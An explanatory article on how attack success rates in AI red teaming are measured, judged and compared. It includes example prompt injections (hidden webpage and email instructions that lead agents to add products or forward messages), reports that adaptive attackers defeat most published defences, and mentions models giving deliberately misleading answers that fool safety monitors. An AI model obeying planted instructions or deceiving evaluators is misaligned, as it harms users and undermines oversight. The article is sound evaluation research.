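# What an attack success rate tells you about an AI system facing adaptive attackers

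## What is counted when an attack succeeds

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks in a test that got an AI system to do something it should not do. It comes from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points before someone hostile does. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, publish these rates in the documents that accompany a new model. Researchers use them to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works.

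### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer forbids. Suppose a homework assistant's developer has forbidden it to write whole essays for pupils. A pupil tells the assistant that she is a teacher who needs a sample answer, and it writes the essay. The pupil is both the user and the attacker, and her opponent is the developer. Because she sees every reply, she can reword a request that fails and try again.

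In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as browsing the web or sending email, and as it works it reads material that strangers wrote. Suppose a user asks an agent to turn a recipe page into a shopping list, and the page's owner has hidden white text on a white background telling any AI to add a particular brand of olive oil. The injection succeeds if that brand ends up on the list.

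More serious injections work the same way. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). An attacker sends an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. The user asks an agent only for a summary of the inbox, but the agent forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

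For a long time, red teams tried inventive prompts and reported examples of such failures without calculating percentages. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red teaming as a form of measurement, in 2022 Ganguli and colleagues scaled up planned red teaming, and Perez and colleagues had language models write the attack prompts. Few people will read every transcript when there are thousands of attacks, so a percentage becomes the obvious summary. By 2025, the ASR had become a primary metric in the field, as *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the same move from qualitative findings to rates, and object that ASR means different things in different studies and sometimes within one study.

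Rates for prompt injection were published later. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gave a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the later Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rates down by type of product, number of attempts and safeguards. The technology news site VentureBeat slightly overstated the change when it called prompt injection a known risk "that no one quantified" for years until that card.

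### One test run

An attack success rate is calculated from many single attempts, each of which goes through the same stages. Suppose testers are attacking an email assistant. They first choose a goal, which is the harmful outcome they want. Here, they want the assistant to forward a dummy file to an address they control. Then they write the attack input, in this case an email with a planted instruction. In a jailbreak test, the goal is usually a forbidden request, and the attack rewords or adds to that request in a way that might get it past the model. Chouldechova and colleagues formally treat the attack as a transformation of the plain request. They allow the transformation to leave the request unchanged, so simply asking also counts as an attack.

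The input next passes through the safeguards. In some of its products, Anthropic uses probes to check incoming material for text that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier, a smaller AI model, to stop dangerous actions before they are carried out. The main model runs between the two and is itself trained to refuse. The final output is a response, either text or an action.

Finally, a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a program or a model. For the email assistant, a simple program is enough, because it only has to check whether the file was sent. Anthropic uses this kind of checker in its browser tests. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because someone or something has to read the answer and decide whether it actually contains what was forbidden. Testers use human readers, programs that search for telltale phrases, or a second language model,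 and all of them make mistakes.

This procedure involves two decisions about counting. The first is whether to count attacks that the model never saw. If the assistant never opened the planted email, the attack failed, but not because the assistant resisted it. Anthropic therefore runs its browser tests in environments where the model always sees the attack. A tester who counts unseen attacks as failures will get a lower attack success rate from the same model.

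The other decision is what counts as success. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes follow-up tests in which weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. The attack succeeded if success means that the user got something the safeguards should have stopped, but failed if it means that the user gained an ability not available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second definition. Still, because the same transcript counts as a success under one definition and a failure under the other, testers have to choose between them before they start counting.

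### From verdicts to a rate

The testers record each verdict in a table as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Here is an invented test with five goals and ten attempts at each.

| Goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
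| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the 50 attempts succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 5/50, or 10%. One of the five goals was reached at least once, so the ASR per goal is 1/5, or 20%. Both figures are correct, and both are called the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues start from the fraction of attacks judged successful, while the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats the rate as the fraction of goals met. The ASR per goal is more exactly called ASR@10, the share of goals reached at least once within ten attempts.

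The two rates are not interchangeable. If the five successes had been spread evenly, one to each goal, the rate per attempt would still be 10%, but the rate per goal would be 100%. When every goal gets the same number of attempts, the rate per goal is always at least as high as the rate per attempt, because a goal achieved even once counts in full towards the rate per goal, but counts towards the rate per attempt only by the fraction of its attempts that succeeded. The 10% in the table also doesn't match the success rate for any single goal, since half the attempts at goal B succeeded and none of the attempts at the other goals did.

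Real results behave in the same way. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic printed both figures for a test by the security firm Gray Swan, whose automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. A scenario is a test setting with its own task, tools and attack goal. Without extra safeguards and with the model's extended reasoning switched on, the results were these:

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts | ASR per attempt | Scenarios that fell |
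|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 8,000 | 0.56% | 13 (about 33%) |
| Computer use | 14 | 2,800 | 0.54% | 1 (about 7%) |

The attack success rate per attempt was about the same in coding and computer use. However, the roughly 45 successes in coding were spread over a third of the scenarios, while the 15 or so in computer use all came from a single scenario. A developer would therefore look for a general weakness in coding and a specific vulnerability in computer use.

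The choice of what to count also affects headlines. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged, which is the rate per attempt. Anthropic's figures for the same model also show that attacks succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios, so counting by scenario would have given 63%. OpenAI published a robustness score for GPT-5.5, where a higher number is better, so a reader comparing the two companies has to invert one of the scales first.

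### Blocked attacks, failed attacks and false alarms

Some developers report a block rate, the share of attack inputs or actions that a safeguard stops, instead of an ASR. Subtracting the block rate from 100% gives the ASR only when both figures count the same events.

Suppose testers send 100 attack inputs. An input filter stops 60 of them, and the model refuses 30 of the 40 that get through. It answers the other ten, but the judge finds two of the answers too vague to be useful, so eight attacks succeed. The filter's block rate is 60%, but the ASR of the whole system is 8%, not the 40% you would get by subtracting the block rate from 100%. Block rate and ASR may also differ for the fix that Anthropic made after the Amazon report. A new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.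 That block rate covers only one technique, so it does not apply to attacks in general.

Conversely, an attack can succeed even though the system blocks it. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier stops a request, the system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. The classifier reacts to the subject of the request and is not meant to catch prompt injections. In the coding test on Anthropic's September 2026 card, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and the injections worked on 9.77% of the requests it answered. None worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Someone who read the 95% as a block rate would expect an ASR of at most 5%, but the actual ASR was 9.26% per attempt.

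This was also the first card to include the older model's answers in these tests. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts and 27 scenarios, compared with 0.56% and 13 on its own card two months before. The handover is a likely reason, since the older model answered 57% of the requests in the later test. Users interact with the whole arrangement, so the later figures are probably more useful, though they are a weaker measure of Opus 5 itself.

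A second weakness of block rates is that a filter can get a perfect one by blocking every input. The system behind it then has an ASR of zero but is useless. Testers therefore also need to report the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the safeguard stops. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter compares this to a medical test, which must identify both the sick and the healthy, and warns that a model that refuses anything sensitive will score well if testers only count refusals.

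Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may therefore get past the classifier and still reach only harmless material within the margin. In some subjects, harmless and harmful requests are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* points out that researchers looking for a treatment sometimes have to make the dangerous compound that causes the disease. Their request may look much like one from somebody planning harm.

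Testers can see whether a model that refuses more attacks also helps less with legitimate work by measuring both. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate or borderline ones that they ought to help with, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%, but Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 91.55% of the legitimate requests, against 99.82% for Opus 5. After Anthropic revised the test for its September card, Sonnet 5's lead on refusals grew, with 90.7% against 83.6%, and its gap on legitimate work shrank, with 96.9% against 99.7%.

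A count of blocks without a rate is even harder to interpret. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both can be true if most of the blocked requests were harmless. For example, a filter that receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, might block 95 of the attacks and 1% of everything else, which is about 10,000 harmless requests. Halving the false-positive rate would then cut the number of blocks by nearly half without letting more attacks through. But a filter that had become less strict and missed more attacks could produce the same drop, so distinguishing the two requires a test with known attacks.

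### Which attacks, and how many tries

Testers also decide where the attacks come from. They choose a fixed attack set beforehand and do not change it in response to the defence. The Gray Swan benchmark on the Opus 5 card, for example, uses 1,130 prompt injections that participants in a public competition had devised and that had worked across several models. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, or its responses, and changes method based on what they learn. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks but fail against new ones.

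The success rate also depends on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal. Anthropic allowed ten per scenario in its browser test of Opus 5 and 200 in the coding test. VentureBeat took figures from the Opus 4.6 card for an agent operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

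## What quantity the rate estimates

The attack success rates of 17.8%, 78.6% and 57.1% all describe one model doing one kind of work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that a rate depends on the model and on how the testers attacked it, how they scored the results, which attackers they had in mind and how they chose their cases. So a reader can't tell whether 17.8% is good or bad without knowing what the testers were trying to estimate.

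### From the test to the claim

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of an unobserved quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, and that anyone who compares two rates is comparing two estimands. They use a drug trial as an example. Suppose 65% of the patients who took a new drug are alive three years later, compared with 40% of those who took the old one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the new drug because of them is making a claim about the estimands, which are the survival rates in the whole patient population.

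*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in an ordinary AI benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The difference between two models can be significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

To define the estimand behind an ASR, Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the threat model, which in computer security is a statement of what attackers want, know, can access and can spend. Their version has three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution sets out which harmful requests attackers make, and how often they make each one. The conditions cover the attacker's method, information and resources, for example whether they can practise on the target itself or only on a different model. Together these define a probability:

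The attack success rate estimates *a*, the probability that, for a goal drawn at random from the goal distribution, an attack under the stated conditions produces a response that meets the success criteria.

For the email assistant described earlier, the criteria might require the whole file to leave the company, or only a summary of it. The goals might be mostly theft or mostly deletion, and the attacker might be able to send one email or a hundred. Each combination has its own value of *a*. The testers also have to decide how to combine several attempts at a goal into one verdict, because ASR@1 and ASR@10 estimate different probabilities.

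Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, and recruiting more patients would not fix that.

### 392 tries against one

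Their main example of such a mismatch comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared their own new jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. GCG uses an automated search to find a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31.

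For each goal, the new method collected 392 responses, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge evaluated that one. GCG refined its string over 500 steps but then collected only one response. The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

If each try at a goal has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, all 392 fail with probability 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so at least one succeeds about 98% of the time. On average, that goal adds 0.01 successes to a rate that allows one try and about 0.98 to a rate that allows 392. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this difference to the difference between marking an exam question correct only if the student's first attempt is right and marking it correct if any of several attempts is right.

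Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger method, but we can't tell by comparing 0.89 with 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would score GCG on the best of 392 of the strings it tried along the way. They also reran part of the experiment, sampling 49 responses to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random. Randomness had lowered the chance of success for many requests while raising it slightly above zero for others, and a small chance per try is often enough to produce at least one success in 49. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, but much of that effect seems to have come from counting the best of many tries.

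Repetition may also explain a clever jailbreak's score. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline of sending each plain request once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 plain requests to the same model 50 times each, at a very random setting, and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, give or take four points, and most of the others were below 60%.

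The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the judges to agree on most responses. Even if the judges agree somewhat less often than expected, a single try at the plain request was a poor baseline for methods that had 50 tries.

Besides the number of tries, the label can hide whether the rate is for a single template or for the best template on each goal. Suppose an attacker has two prompt templates, and each works on a different half of the goals. Either template alone has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both reaches every goal. Researchers have published both kinds of figure as "Top-1 ASR". It also matters whether the attacker tuned the templates on the same goals used for scoring, since that can inflate the rate.

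### Requests that are not harmful

Testers rarely know what real attackers ask for, so they write their own list of requests or reuse someone else's. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of content that AI companies forbid. These requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, when sent once without a jailbreak. In some categories, such as adult content, they succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. Some of these successes may not show that a model was unsafe. The adult-content requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how adult websites charge subscribers, and it is hard to see what policy a helpful answer to either would break.

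Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten requests in that category with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time, under which users could not "perform or facilitate" political campaigning or lobbying. Complying with one request, on how to target undecided voters with AI-written messages, would clearly have broken the policy. Seven others were borderline, and two were clearly not violations.

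Much of the problem came from how the requests were worded. Most of the ten requests asked whether the model *could* do something, and many gave no candidate, issue or group of voters. Llama 3 answered several by asking for details and others with generic advice. It refused only the one clear violation, so a judge that counts every response except a refusal as a success would give these attacks a 90% success rate, even though the model refused the only request it should have.

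The audit covered ten requests, and the researchers who did it were arguing a case. A stricter reader could reclassify some of the borderline requests, since even general advice might "facilitate" a campaign. We can't infer from the audit how many of the other 150 requests have the same fault, but it does show that a high rate may reflect the list of requests more than the model.

Comparisons between categories are also unreliable because nobody has checked that the requests in each are equally hard to get past a model. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder. The comparison would make sense if the requests were a fair sample of what users send, because the two rates would estimate how often the system misbehaves in each area.

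### What counts as a success

Red-teaming papers often don't state their success criteria. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 of these papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model.

Definitions of a successful attack range from "the model did not refuse" to "the instructions would actually work". In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) applied a test closer to the second definition to a sample of multi-step responses that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. An AI model checked each step against web sources and checked that the steps came in a workable order. In three of the datasets, between 22% and 51% of the sampled responses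 failed. In the fourth, all 77 passed. No human settled the disagreements between the AI model and the original labels, so these percentages don't show how many of the labels were wrong.

The stricter definition isn't always better, either. Wu and colleagues point out that a model should refuse some requests outright, such as one for a chemical weapon, and that even an incorrect answer to such a request means the safeguards failed. A developer checking whether a model refuses when it should would count that answer as a successful attack, but someone estimating how much real help attackers get would leave it out.

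The choice of definition matters even more for some models. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that advanced models sometimes respond to a harmful request with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong. These responses fooled every output-based monitor they tested. Wu and colleagues ran five types of judge on 154 such responses, and the judges counted between 57% and 96% as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' own step-by-step method still counted 42%. Many of those verdicts are correct if success means only that the model did not refuse.

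### How judge errors change the rate

Even after the testers settle on a definition of success, the judge will sometimes misapply it. Two rates describe its errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge correctly counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) here is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

Take 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of *a*. There are 1,000 × *a* real successes, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. There are 1,000 × (1 − *a*) failures, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives the rate that the testers should expect to report:

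expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The expected attack success rate is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. If no attacks succeeded, the expected rate would still be 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge generally overstates low rates and understates high ones. For a well-defended system, false positives matter most because nearly all attacks fail, and the judge could miscount any of those failures as a success.

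If the judge made the same errors on every system, it would at least rank them correctly, provided it did better than guessing. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which it does not. Attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. Those figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other:

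- 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60
- 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

The judge labels 80% of the responses correctly on both systems, but it tends to overcount successful attacks on one and undercount them on the other. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

Wan and colleagues found something similar in real outputs. They attacked two Llama models with GCG, collected 520 responses from each, and ran eight judges on the same responses. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and found little difference between the models, with success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct why:

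| Model | Harmful responses (human labels) | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22 of 520 | 7 | 11 | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26 of 520 | 6 | 34 | 7.7% |

The tool missed most of the harmful responses from both models. Its false positive rate was about 2% on Llama 2 and 7% on Llama 3, and that difference produced the gap. Of the 34 harmless responses it flagged from Llama 3, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool was given only the response, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look violent. The HarmBench classifier, another judge, put the models in the opposite order, at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. That second gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

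The ASR also depends on the cutoff for success. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Only one person labelled these responses, and another might have labelled some of them differently. Under six of the eight judges, the two models' rates were also within a point of each other. Under all eight, a different attack, which disables refusal inside the model, scored 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG. Judge error can easily reverse a gap of a few points, but it is unlikely to account for one that large.

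A judge's error rate depends heavily on which responses it grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from attacks on four models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge was 45% accurate on one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's. However, people labelled only responses that an earlier AI judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most obvious refusals. Wu and colleagues tested judges on 262 responses from which they had removed ambiguous cases, and accuracy ranged from 81% to 92%. An ordinary test contains both easy and hard cases, so its judge's accuracy probably falls somewhere between these results.

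The chance of a false positive also grows with repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one in a batch of 50 harmless responses about 40% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a best-of-N attack, which makes many tries and needs only one to work, had the highest success rate. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that humans had confirmed as harmful, the best-of-N attack had the lowest. The 83% for repeated plain requests may be too high for the same reason, since one wrong verdict in 50 was enough to count a goal as reached.

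### Correcting for the judge

If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can run the formula backwards:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier example, (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) recovers the true rate of 1%. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges, with the judge's error rates estimated from a sample of responses that people have labelled.

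When the true rate is low, the corrected rate depends heavily on that sample. If the testers estimate the FPR at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate rises from 1% to about 2.2%. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and the raw rate is 30%, testers need about 200 labelled examples to get an uncertainty range less than ten percentage points wide. That might be precise enough to compare two weak systems, but it would be little use for a system whose true rate is around 1%.

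A judge's error rates can differ from model to model, so testers who measure them only once to save on labeling costs may draw wrong conclusions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this reuse of error rates on answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 38 percentage points on one model's answers but by only nine on the other's, and a comparison that reused one model's error rates ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler did not study attacks, but there is good reason to expect the same problem there, because the accuracy of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also varied from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

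No formula can correct a measured attack success rate of zero if the judge misses most successful attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies an AI judge that reviewed the work of agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred. The paper concludes that when such a judge reports 0%, nobody can put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

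### Searching for failures without measuring them

A red teamer could object that the job is to find holes. One working attack proves that a hole exists, whatever the goal distribution, and the developer can start fixing it right away. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", and that not all of it can or should produce measurements. Their argument applies when someone turns the results into a rate that others may compare.

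Kaur accepts the criticisms of those rates but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. In Kaur's account, a test is useful evidence if its results would differ between a safe system and an unsafe one. If an attack works on 90% of tries against unsafe systems and 10% against safe ones, a try is nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. If the attack works 90% of the time on unsafe systems and 85% on safe ones, a try is only one and a half times as likely to fail against a safe system. The success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so a tester who wants to use a failed attack as evidence of safety also has to know how often the attack works on safe systems.

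## Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Many well-known attacks now fail against most leading models, but newer attacks still beat some of those models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) planted a standard malicious instruction in 80 simulated office and travel tasks and gave the tasks to GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, with no added defence. The instruction never worked. They then had a program write new malicious instructions for the same tasks and revise them after each failure. The program hijacked the model in 75% of the tasks.

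### The attacker chooses last

The attacks in a fixed, or static, set predate the test, so the ASR on that set estimates how often those past attacks work. Attackers, however, can study the finished defence before choosing their inputs. Using the ASR as a forecast therefore requires assuming that future attacks will resemble past ones.

Much of machine learning assumes without trouble that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. A program that recognises cats in this year's photos will probably recognise them in next year's, because nobody is choosing the photos to fool it. But attackers change their wording and look for the inputs that the defence handles worst.

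In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Nasr and colleagues apply the same principle to AI. They think testers should assume that attackers know the design of the defence and have plenty of computing power.

Image recognition research had already faced this problem. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defences against this did well in their developers' own tests. Other researchers, including Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, broke such defences with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom took part in that work, think that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago. This is partly because text is harder to attack automatically. A program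 can alter a picture in tiny steps and measure whether each one helps, but it has to change text in whole pieces, such as words, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

### Degrees of adaptiveness

Adaptive attackers differ in how skilled they are, what they know about the defence, what they can see of the system, whether they learn from failures and how many tries they get. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured several of these differences in a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated jobs. In one, the user asks for a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the agent record vital signs in a health tracker. Sixteen AI agents write the injections, share notes and watch how the target responds, with up to 320 tries per scenario.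 The attack goals are mostly harmless, so to do well a model has to ignore instructions that didn't come from its user, rather than just recognise harmful ones.

Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker most when the defence relies on a hidden check. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise, and MELON raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. An automated attacker often got past this check by chance, and it did better once the researchers explained the method to it.

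Attackers differ in how much access they have to the target system. An attacker with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate which changes to an input are likely to help the attack. Others see only the final output, or only scores, such as a filter's confidence that a text is malicious. Some can also read the target's written reasoning, which developers often hide.

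Feedback from attempts at one goal can help an attacker with that goal and with later ones. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers a database of strategies that had worked before. In some runs they kept the database fixed, and in others the attackers added each new strategy that worked.

| Attacker's advantage | Target | ASR without it | ASR with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how the defence works | Llama 3.3 70B with MELON | 76% | 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
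| Sees the target's reasoning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 39% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Learns from earlier scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 95% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Has 320 tries instead of 150 | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Runs on Gemini 4 Argon instead of Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | Kurakin and colleagues |

These are all rates per scenario. The set-ups differ from row to row, so comparing them doesn't show which advantage helps an attacker most. But the attacker's skill clearly matters. Against Gemini 4 Argon, attackers running on Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash reached none of the 100 goals in 150 tries, while attackers running on Argon reached 13. A tester with only the weaker attackers would have reported an adaptive ASR of zero.

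Transfer attacks are easy to confuse with adaptive ones. A transfer attack is developed against one system and then tried on another. Its developer may have worked hard to adapt it, but to the original system. Kurakin and colleagues report that injections from a public competition run by Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Their own attackers still reached a 34% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon. Adaptation may not account for the whole difference, because their test used harmless goals and switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside the model.

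The other kind is a generic optimiser run unchanged, such as GCG, which automatically searches for a string of characters to add to a request. Nobody has adjusted the search to the defence, though it can look adaptive because it starts again for each target. If a filter screens everything the model reads, for example, a generic optimiser searches for text that sways the model without favouring text that will pass the filter. An adaptive attacker changes the search so that it also rewards passing the filter.

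Small changes to an attack can be enough to defeat a defense. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that the developers of Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, had tested it against an attack on the numbers that represent words inside the model. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack, and it then succeeded every time on both models the developers had released.

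### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported an attack success rate near zero. Three of them change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a safety prompt tuned automatically against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON use a check that attackers are not supposed to know about.

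In every attack, the attacker proposed some inputs, scored how close each came to the goal, selected the most promising and updated its approach before proposing more. The researchers used four families of attack, which differ mainly in how they propose new inputs. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate helpful changes to an input. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Search methods have a language model rewrite the best candidates so far, and human attackers rely on their own judgment. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought were most likely to work.

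Most of the defences fell to attack success rates above 90%. The rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the attack on StruQ worked in every case tried. Against MetaSecAlign it was 96%, compared with the 2% that its developers had reported on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks. The 80 tasks mentioned earlier also come from AgentDojo. On those tasks, the standard injection and the search method gave these rates:

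| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

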